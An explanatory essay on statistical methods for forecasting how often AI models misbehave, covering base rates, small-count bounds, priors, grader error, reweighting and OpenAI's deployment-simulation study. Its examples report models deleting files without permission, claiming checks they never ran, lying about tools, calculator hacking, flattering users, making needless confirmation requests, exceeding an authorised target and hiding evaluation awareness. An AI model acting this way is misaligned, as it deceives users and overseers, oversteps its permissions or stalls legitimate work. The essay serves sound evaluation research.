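These findings mean different things for someone who has seen one shocking conversation and someone who has seen many slightly troubling ones. Suppose one in 20 comparable models is careless and deletes a user's files without permission in 9 of every 1,000 sessions, while the others do so in 1 of every 1,000. A tester opens one randomly chosen session with a new model and finds that the model deleted the user's files without permission.

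A careless model is nine times as likely to produce this transcript, so the transcript is as strong a piece of evidence as a card worth 90 per cent. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 19 by nine gives 9 to 19, or a 32 per cent chance that the model is careless. A tester who forgot the base rate would say 90 per cent, and one who remembered it but misjudged the evidence as the card players did would say about 21 per cent. The model's expected rate of deletions is 3.6 per 1,000 sessions, well above the average of 1.4 for all models but far below the 9 that a tester might infer from the transcript.

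Now suppose the tester found the transcript on social media, after users had run a million sessions. By then, a careful model would have deleted files about 1,000 times and a careless one about 9,000 times. Someone would probably have posted an example in either case, so the transcript is almost worthless as evidence of which kind of model it is, and the chance that the model is careless should stay close to 5 per cent. But the transcript is just as shocking as before, so a reader who focuses on how bad the failure is and neglects the number of sessions will overreact.

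In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, 96 per cent of participants correctly stayed at 50 per cent when a card was obviously uninformative. It is harder to see that the posted transcript is weak evidence. A reader can discover this by asking how likely she would have been to see such a transcript if the model were no worse than average.

A tester needs a different correction when the evidence is 20 mildly worrying transcripts. Suppose she reads 20 random sessions, and in each one the model slightly overstates what it has done. Careless models do this in 55 per cent of sessions and other models in 45 per cent. The first transcript raises the chance that the model is careless from 5 to 6 per cent, and she could easily dismiss it. If she dismisses each of the others too, she will never become worried. But 15 of the transcripts together raise the chance above one half, and all 20 raise it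 to 74 per cent. The full set is much stronger evidence than the single deleted folder.

Whether people worry too much or too little probably depends on how they read the transcripts. Someone who reads all twenty at once may neglect how many there are and worry too little. Someone who revises her opinion after each one, giving it 1.3 times its proper weight, would reach 90 per cent instead of 74.

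The calculation also assumes that the transcripts are independent and that the tester counted the good sessions too. If she read 40 sessions and 20 were fine, the evidence from the two halves cancels out and the chance stays at 5 per cent. If all twenty transcripts came from variations on one prompt, they might provide little more evidence than one or two independent transcripts.

### A five-step correction

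Kahneman and Tversky designed their 1977 procedure for an expert who has a strong impression of one case and some knowledge of similar cases. Their example is a publisher who thinks a novel will sell 12,000 copies, when similar novels average 4,000. The procedure can also be applied to a newly released coding model, with assumed numbers. Suppose a tester wants to forecast the share of the model's first-month coding sessions in which it claims to have run a check that it never ran.

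1. Choose a reference class. The developer's last three models are the closest comparison, but three cases say little about the range of outcomes. All language models would give more cases, many of them irrelevant. The tester settles on 20 recent coding models from several developers.

2. Estimate the distribution of outcomes in that class. The average model makes the false claim in 5 per cent of sessions, and nine in ten models fall between 1 and 9 per cent.

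3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is known about this case. After a weekend's use, the tester thinks the model is worse than all but one in twenty of its kind. Her estimate is 9 per cent.

4. Judge how predictable the outcome is. The measure is the correlation between forecasts like this one and what later happens. The tester thinks that, given two new models, she could tell which would do worse 70 per cent of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, which Kahneman and Tversky accept as a crude estimate of the correlation.

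5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average. The corrected forecast is 5 + 0.4 × (9 − 5) = 6.6 per cent.

The same correction lowers the publisher's forecast. He believes he could order 80 per cent of pairs correctly, so the correlation is 0.6 and the forecast falls to 8,800 copies.

The correction assumes that the tester's intuitive estimate was as extreme as her impression. She can check this by comparing the share of models that gave her a worse impression with the share that had a higher rate than she forecast. Here both are 5 per cent, so the assumption holds. If she had already moved her estimate towards the average, the fifth step would adjust it a second time.

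Step one is easier if the tester forecasts a quantity that is easy to compare across cases. Kahneman and Tversky note that the costs of two engineering projects may have little in common, while the percentages by which they exceed their budgets are easy to compare. A tester could similarly forecast the ratio of a new model's failure rate to its predecessor's, and use the ratios from earlier releases as the reference class.

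The tester also needs a range. Intuitive ranges are usually far too narrow. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, the true value typically fell outside people's 98 per cent ranges more than 25 per cent of the time. They suggest starting with the range for the whole class and multiplying its width by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation from step four. The coding models' range is 8 points wide, and √(1 − 0.4²) is 0.92. Although the weekend's use moved the forecast, it narrowed the range only slightly, to about 7.3 points, or roughly 3 to 10 per cent.

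Corrected forecasts will almost never identify an exceptionally bad model in advance. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but argue that a fallible forecaster who tries to identify such models will also wrongly label many ordinary ones as bad. If missing a bad model would do serious harm, a safety team can leave the forecast at 6.6 per cent and prepare for a rate of 10 per cent.

### Judging how predictable the outcome is

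The fourth step is the weakest, because it replaces an intuition about the model with an intuition about the forecaster's own skill. Kahneman and Tversky warn that once people know an outcome, they overestimate how predictable it was. People also remember the times when a strong first impression proved right. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure, and they present it as a suggestion for better practice.

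Converting pairs to a correlation adds another error. If forecasts and outcomes jointly follow a bell curve, the forecasts of someone who orders 70 per cent of pairs correctly have a correlation of 0.59 with the outcomes, compared with the crude estimate of 0.4. The crude rule therefore pulls the forecast too far towards the average. The table shows the effect on the forecast for the coding model, for which the intuitive estimate was 9 per cent and the average was 5 per cent.

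| Pairs ordered correctly | Crude correlation | Forecast | Bell-curve correlation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 5.8% | 0.31 | 6.2% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 6.6% | 0.59 | 7.4% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 7.4% | 0.81 | 8.2% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 8.2% | 0.95 | 8.8% |

The tester's estimate of her own skill affects the forecast more than the choice of formula does. If she isn't sure whether she would get 60 or 80 per cent of pairs right, her forecast could be anywhere from 6.2 to 8.2 per cent on the bell-curve figures. She would do better to report that range than to pick a value in the middle.

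Two testers can find an upper limit on how well their ratings predict later outcomes by independently rating the same set of models. If their ratings are equally noisy, the correlation between them is their reliability, and neither tester's ratings can have a correlation with any later outcome above the square root of that reliability. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.36, for example, the limit is 0.6, however confident either tester feels. Testers who use the same prompts may share the same errors, which would raise the correlation between their ratings and make the limit too high.

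A written record of past forecasts is better still, because the tester can calculate the correlation directly. But the record has to be fairly long. With eight past forecasts and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent range for the true correlation is about −0.3 to 0.9. A tester who has followed only eight releases could forecast several kinds of misbehaviour for each and pool the results, although forecasts about the same model will tend to succeed or fail together.

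## Estimating a failure rate from few or no failures

A forecaster who knows the number of failures and the number of trials can calculate how strong the evidence is instead of judging by feel. Suppose a tester draws a fair sample of 1,000 of a model's real conversations and finds no bad answers. (No formula for chance can correct the bias in an unfair sample.) The observed failure rate is zero, but the model may still fail sometimes, and the tester wants to know how often.

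### The rule of three

If the model fails in a share p of conversations, and the failures are independent, the chance that all N conversations go well is (1 − p)^N. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

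p ≈ 3 / N

By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 conversations with no failures gives an upper bound of 3 failures per 1,000. If the model handles 10 million conversations a day, that still allows 30,000 failures a day. The tester would need a million conversations without a failure to bring the bound down to 30 a day.

The 3 in 3/N is for 95 per cent confidence, and it becomes 2.3 for 90 per cent and 4.6 for 99 per cent. The confidence level is the minimum probability that a model with a failure rate above the bound would fail the test. At 95 per cent, a model with a rate above 3/N would pass less than one time in 20. This doesn't mean that a model that passes is 95 per cent likely to have a rate below 3/N. If nearly all models have a higher rate than that, one that passes probably does too, and passed by chance.

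### Ranges for small counts

The usual standard error is no help when a test has few or no failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it shrinks to zero when there are no failures, which would imply that the tester is certain of the failure rate. With only a few failures, the confidence interval calculated from it can extend below zero.

The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, avoids both faults. For 3 failures in 10,000 trials, it runs from 6 to 88 per 100,000. The lower end is the rate at which 3 or more failures would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. For a test of N trials with no failures, the upper end is 3.7/N instead of 3/N, because this interval allows only 2.5 per cent for error on that side.

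Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary. They prefer Wilson's interval, which contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors of it, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. Wilson's interval is 10 to 88 per 100,000 and the Bayesian interval is 11 to 88, so the choice hardly affects the upper end.

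Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of up to 100 questions, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent range contained the true rate 92.5 per cent of the time. The range is less reliable when failures are rare, even in much bigger tests. If the true rate is 30 per 100,000, the range from 10,000 conversations misses it whenever the test has one failure or none, so it contains the true rate only about 80 per cent of the time.

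### Laplace's rule and Jeffreys smoothing

Often a forecaster needs one number as well as a range. Laplace's rule estimates the rate from K failures in N trials as

(K + 1) / (N + 2)

Laplace smoothing estimates the failure rate as (K + 1)/(N + 2) after K failures in N trials. This is the average of the posterior when every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. For no failures in 1,000 trials, it gives about 100 per 100,000. Jeffreys smoothing, (K + ½)/(N + 1), uses a prior that puts more weight on rates close to 0 or 1, and it gives about 50 per 100,000.

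Williams and colleagues used Jeffreys smoothing because they measured a forecast's error as the ratio between the predicted and actual rates, which could be infinite if either rate were zero. In a sample of 200,000 conversations, smoothing turns a count of zero into an estimated rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

The two estimates differ by about a factor of two when there are no failures, and they converge as failures accumulate. With 3 failures in 10,000, they are 40 and 35 per 100,000. Neither uses what people already know about language models. Before any test, both put the failure rate at 50 per cent, which is far too high for a kind of misbehaviour that earlier models showed in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers.

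### A prior from earlier models

Suppose comparable earlier models misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 conversations on average, and the tester gives this average as much weight as 20,000 conversations of her own. She then calculates as though she had already seen 2 failures in 20,000. If m is the earlier average and M its weight, the estimate is

(m × M + K) / (M + N)

With no failures in 10,000 new conversations, the estimated failure rate is 2/30,000, or 6.7 per 100,000. Statisticians call the method beta-binomial because it describes the prior with a beta distribution and the failures with a binomial one. It also gives a range, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about 16 per 100,000, compared with 30 from the rule of three. Without the prior, the tester would have needed 19,000 conversations without a failure to reach the same limit.

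The answer depends heavily on the weight, as these estimates per 100,000 show.

| Weight of the prior, in conversations | 0 failures in 10,000 | 3 failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.7 | 26.7 |
| 20,000 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| 200,000 | 9.5 | 11.0 |

After a clean test, a small weight gives the lowest estimate in the table, well below the 5 per 100,000 from Jeffreys smoothing. It is therefore not the cautious choice, even though it relies less on the past. A small weight implies that earlier models varied widely, with most hardly ever failing and a few failing often, so a clean test suggests that the new model is one that hardly ever fails. A tester should choose a small weight only if earlier models did vary that much.

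### Estimating the weight

Several past models can show how much they varied. If their lasting rates have an average of m and a variance of V, the weight is approximately

M = m / V

If the average failure rate is 10 per 100,000, a weight of 20,000 means that the standard deviation between models is 7 per 100,000. As with the batting averages, V is the variance of the measured rates minus the part due to sampling error. Estimating the prior from past data in this way is called empirical Bayes.

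OpenAI's four GPT-5 models had an average harassment rate of 55 per 100,000. Their lasting rates had a standard deviation of about 16 per 100,000, so the weight M is 0.00055 / 0.00016², or roughly 22,000 conversations. The same calculation gives different weights for four other kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues measured.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Average per 100,000 | Standard deviation of lasting rates | Weight |
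|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80 | 24 | 14,000 |
| Hate | 27 | 14 | 14,000 |
| Harassment | 55 | 16 | 22,000 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24 | 8 | 41,000 |
| Unsafe answers on self-harm | 5 | 0 | No finite estimate |

The four models' self-harm rates differed by less than chance alone would usually produce. Taken literally, the formula would give the prior infinite weight, so new test results wouldn't change the estimate. But four models are too few to show that all models have the same rate, so a forecaster should limit the prior's weight.

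The other estimates are rough too. If rates follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent range for the harassment weight runs from about 1,400 to 90,000 conversations. The estimated rate for a new model with no harassing answers in 10,000 conversations could then be anywhere from 7 to 50 per 100,000. A tester who can't narrow the weight can reduce its effect by collecting more data. With 60 harassing answers in 200,000 conversations, the same range of weights gives estimates of only 30 to 38 per 100,000.

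### Related prompts and repeated answers

N in these formulas is the number of independent conversations. When test prompts come in related groups, we can divide N by the design effect from survey statistics, 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results from the same group.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this on real test results. GSM-Symbolic is a test that produces many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score across different draws of 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. The correlation between versions of the same template was about 0.74, so the design effect was 7.7 and the 100 problems gave as much information as about 13 independent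 ones. Grouping mattered less on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 programming tasks from two software projects gave as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

Suppose a safety tester writes 500 templates, makes 20 versions of each, and finds no failures in the 10,000 conversations. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5 and the 10,000 conversations are equivalent to about 950 independent ones. Her upper bound is then roughly 315 per 100,000 instead of 30.

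She can't estimate ρ from the clean test. Miller's correction for grouped questions multiplies together the deviations of related answers from the average, and in a clean test every deviation is zero. Even when there are failures, a test with very few groups gives little information about how groups differ. Qiu estimated 95 per cent ranges by resampling the software projects in each test. With two projects the ranges contained the true score 53 per cent of the time, and with one project they never did. When Qiu took ρ from earlier models' results and widened the ordinary ranges to match, they contained the true score 94 to 95 per cent of the time.

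Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. In an example of Miller's, the prompts' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Under those assumptions, 1,000 prompts with ten answers each give as precise a score as 2,500 prompts with one answer each. If instead one prompt in 1,000 always makes the model fail and the rest never do, repeated answers don't reduce the variance.

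Miller also warns against making answers more consistent by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Doing so can change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. For example, a prompt that causes a failure once in 100 attempts at the normal setting might never cause one at the lowest.

### When the grader is wrong more often than the model

Nobody can read 100,000 conversations, so testers usually have a language model grade them. Suppose the model being tested misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 conversations. The grader catches 9 of the 10, but it also wrongly flags one good conversation in 2,000, or about 50 in total. The tester sees 59 flags and reports nearly six times the true rate. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around her estimate without correcting this error.

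She can correct it if she knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (share of failures caught − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (59 − 50)/0.9, or 10 per 100,000. But the estimate would be 21 if she assumed a false-positive rate of 40 per 100,000, and negative if she assumed 60. To measure a false-positive rate of 50 with a standard error of 5, she would need the grader's verdicts on about 200,000 conversations that she already knew were good.

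It takes much less work to read the 59 flagged conversations and throw out the false alarms. This doesn't find the failure that the grader missed, which is somewhere among the other 99,941 conversations. Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If a grader catches only half of all failures and flags nothing, the upper bound from the rule of three rises from 3/N to 6/N.

False alarms can also hide an improvement. If the next model misbehaves half as often, the expected number of flags falls only from 59 to about 55, and chance alone typically moves the count by 8.

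Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may be imperfect. They used the same graders before and after release, so some errors should cancel when they compare a forecast with the outcome. A forecast can therefore match the measured rate closely even if both differ from the true rate.

### How much failure-free operation is enough

Engineers had to interpret tests that found no failures long before chatbots existed. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers software on which lives depend. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

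Littlewood and Strigini started with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The software therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again without failing. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, it must already have done so once, which would take one machine more than 100,000 years. Similarly, a model that has completed 10,000 conversations without failing has an even chance of failing in the next 10,000. Under the Jeffreys prior, its chance of getting through them is 71 per cent instead of 50, but no such adjustment can make up for a record that is several orders of magnitude too short.

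Fixing faults during a test improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later repairs remove rarer ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a tester can't simply pool failure-free conversations from before and after a patch.

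*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

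Measuring the rate takes much longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The figure of 96 applies to any rare failure, so the same estimate for a chatbot that gives 30 bad answers per 100,000 conversations would take 320,000 conversations. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the cars were 20 per cent safer than people would take 11 billion miles. Testing for less serious events takes far less driving. For example, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate was no worse than the human one.

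In a 2025 mailing-list exchange, the software engineer Derek Jones objected that the figure of 100 cars is arbitrary, and that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow large numbers of cars onto the roads, which regulators must decide before such a fleet exists. A popular chatbot can accumulate millions of conversations in a day, but that evidence arrives only after users have been exposed to any failures.

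Software testers can sometimes get round this by simulating use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depended more on whether testers could trust the simulation and the procedure for judging each output. That procedure has the same role as a chatbot's grader, and its mistakes limit what a longer test can show.

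### Shortening the test with prior evidence

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues object that earlier calculations of the miles required ignore everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. They use conservative Bayesian inference instead. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that an assessor using this method states only what she is prepared to claim in advance, then uses the least favourable prior that fits those claims. If she is already fairly confident in the system, this can reduce the testing required to a feasible amount.

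Suppose a tester wants 95 per cent confidence that a model's failure rate is no more than 10 per 100,000 conversations. By the rule of three, she needs 30,000 conversations without a failure. Suppose also that evidence from earlier models makes her 90 per cent sure that the rate is at most 1 per 100,000, and she has no opinion about what the rate is otherwise. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10 per cent of probability just above her limit, where the problem is hardest to detect. Her odds that the model is acceptable start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1, which takes 8,300 conversations without a failure. The number of conversations she needs changes quickly with her initial confidence.

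| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 per 100,000 | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 70% | 23,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row she already has the confidence she wants, so the conclusion rests entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper describes a similar case, in which an observer sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the software has an even chance of lasting a million. The observer could have started at 46 per cent, in which case the test raised the estimate by only 4 percentage points. Strigini accepts that prior evidence should count, but says that confidence after a period of safe operation still depends heavily on confidence before it.

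The prior therefore needs evidence of its own, and a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a development method has produced acceptable software in all ten earlier projects, Laplace's rule gives it an 11 in 12 chance of doing so again. Littlewood and Strigini add that the new product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way, in which case the earlier record is little evidence of how the new product will perform.

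GPT-5.1 introduced a form of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. By GPT-5.4 the rate was 35 per 100,000. Suppose a tester had based her prior on models that never did this, and given their record the weight of 200,000 conversations. If she then found 7 cases in 20,000 conversations, her estimate would be about 3 per 100,000, less than a tenth of the rate she observed. Before combining a prior with a test, she should check whether the prior makes the test result reasonably likely. Here it does not, since she expected almost no failures and found seven, so she has good reason to set the old record aside.

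## When test conversations differ from real use

When test conversations are not a fair sample of real use, a larger test doesn't remove the bias, but a tester can sometimes correct for it by reweighting the sample. A developer can avoid much of this bias by replaying real conversations through the new model, and OpenAI has checked the accuracy of forecasts made this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

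In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

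The update generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts before users see it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so running more of them wouldn't have revealed it. The A/B test used real conversations, but OpenAI judged them by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. People may well give a flattering answer a thumbs-up. OpenAI had also added such ratings to the update's training, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The model then did well in the A/B test, which measured the approval it had partly been trained to win. Including ten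 times as many users would probably have given the same result with a smaller margin of error.

A brief trial is also likely to miss slow effects. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating of a single answer can't show whether someone who enjoys constant agreement on the first day is worse off for it after a month.

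### How the mismatch arises

A model's failure rate on prompts chosen for their difficulty does not show how often it will fail in ordinary use. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a test based on a security incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This suggests that Astra behaves better on difficult or impossible tasks of that kind, but neither figure estimates how often users will see such behaviour.

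Williams and colleagues tried to convert scores on OpenAI's hard prompts, the Challenging Prompts, into rates in real use. For each kind of disallowed content, they fitted a line to the results of three earlier models:

log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

Three models provide very little data for estimating two unknowns. GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7 per cent of the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and GPT-5.4 failed on none. The fitted line therefore predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 in real use. The actual rate was 11.4 per 100,000, only slightly below GPT-5.2's.

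A test suite can also be too narrow. Nobody was tracking calculator hacking before it appeared in GPT-5.1. Tests for other kinds of misbehaviour could have been ten times as long without measuring it.

Even a broad test suite goes out of date as people start using a model for new purposes and developers give it new tools. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A test set built from the previous year's conversations would have contained too few requests for such advice.

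Even when a test covers the right subjects, a model can behave differently than in real use if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Testers can look for signs of evaluation awareness in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but those signs may be missing. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put this awareness into words.

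### Reweighting

If a tester knows what share of real use each type of conversation makes up, she can correct for a test sample that has the wrong mix. She measures the failure rate for each type separately, multiplies it by that type's share of real use, and adds up the results.

| Type of conversation | Number in test | Failures | Failures per 100,000 | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
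| Coding | 5,000 | 10 | 200 | 20% |
| Factual questions | 4,000 | 2 | 50 | 50% |
| Personal advice | 1,000 | 6 | 600 | 30% |

The test as a whole contains 18 failures, a rate of 180 per 100,000. The reweighted estimate is

0.2 × 200 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 600 = 245 per 100,000

This estimate removes the bias from having too much coding and too little personal advice, but its standard error is higher (77 per 100,000, compared with 42 for the raw rate) because most of the estimate depends on six failures.

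The correction works only if the test conversations of each type resemble real conversations of that type. If the tester chose the personal-advice prompts because they were difficult, 600 per 100,000 is too high and reweighting makes the overall estimate worse. She could divide personal advice into narrower types, such as career questions and mental health crises, but would then have fewer conversations in each.

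Now suppose the test contained no personal advice. Coding and factual questions would contribute 65 failures per 100,000 conversations, and the missing 30 per cent could contribute anything from none to 30,000. Reweighting can't narrow this range, because there are no personal advice conversations to reweight. If the tester rescaled the other two types to cover the missing share, she would get 93 per 100,000, but this assumes that personal advice goes wrong no more often than the rest. She needs either new conversations about personal advice or a rate from a comparable model.

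### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation avoids most of this reweighting by starting with a random sample of real use. Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard everything after it.

2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.

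3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.

4. Fix the graders' instructions and count the share of replies that show each behaviour. This share is the forecast.

5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The new model writes only one reply in each simulated conversation. Its predecessor wrote any earlier replies, so the simulation can miss problems that develop as users and the new model respond to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

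The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. About 700,000 of the conversations came from GPT-5.4, between the 7th and 21st days after its release. They forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and worked out what the method would have predicted for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

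The sample excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using OpenAI's programming interface, users who had opted out of sharing their data, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. Someone who wants to forecast how the model handles uploaded contracts would therefore find no relevant conversations in the sample, like the tester with no personal-advice conversations.

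### Predicting the direction of change

Developers often ask first whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with a new model. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with the hard prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes. In 13 of these 27 comparisons, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

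The two methods differed in only five of the 13 comparisons, and three of those concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to the hard prompts on extremism, so the score never changed, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong prediction. This is a weakness of the hard prompts, because the rate of unsafe answers in real use did change. But without the extremism comparisons, simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 out of 10.

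Simulation's advantage over the hard prompts also shrinks when smaller changes are included. Over all 27 comparisons, simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. Without extremism, simulation was right 17 times out of 24 and the hard prompts 16. Some of the smaller changes were probably due to chance, and no method could reliably have predicted those.

### The previous-rate baseline

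A forecaster who has the last model's rates can also predict that they will stay the same. This previous-rate baseline takes almost no effort, so a more elaborate method should beat it. Simulation did not beat it overall. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. Both methods were typically off by a factor of roughly 1.5.

The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, in responses per 100,000.

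| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation predicted almost exactly the threefold rise in lying about tools, which could not have been predicted from the previous rate. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but that rate rose. Under the scoring rule the researchers had chosen, these two categories and calculator hacking accounted for nearly all of the difference in average score between the methods. The differences in the other 17 categories almost cancelled out.

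The researchers point out that simulation was more accurate than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A forecaster can't split the categories this way, because she learns which rates changed only after release. The split also favours simulation in the first group and the baseline in the second, because the baseline's error is by definition the size of the change.

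A forecaster could instead use simulation only where it predicts a large change. In eight categories, the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation was more accurate than the baseline in four of these and less accurate in the other four. Twenty categories from one release are too few for a firm conclusion, but they give no evidence that a forecaster could have known in advance when to trust the simulation.

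### What the researchers had committed to in advance

Williams and colleagues preregistered their study, publicly filing their predictions and statistical tests before seeing the results. This prevents researchers from picking whichever analysis turns out best. They filed the first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of them looked at the outcomes.

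After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the estimates from the hard prompts and recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made simulation look better by comparison. They report the results at each stage.

| Version | More accurate than previous rate | p | More accurate than hard prompts | p |
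|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Here p is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if simulation were no better than the alternative. None of the three versions shows that simulation is better than assuming no change. In the final comparison with the hard prompts, p is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts were available before release, as a real forecast must be, and their advantage over the hard prompts was not statistically significant.

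### Why a correlation of 0.91 shows less than it seems to

Across all 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the actual rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000. Any method that ranks fabricated facts near the top and evaluation awareness near the bottom will have a high correlation, even if it can't predict whether a particular kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common.

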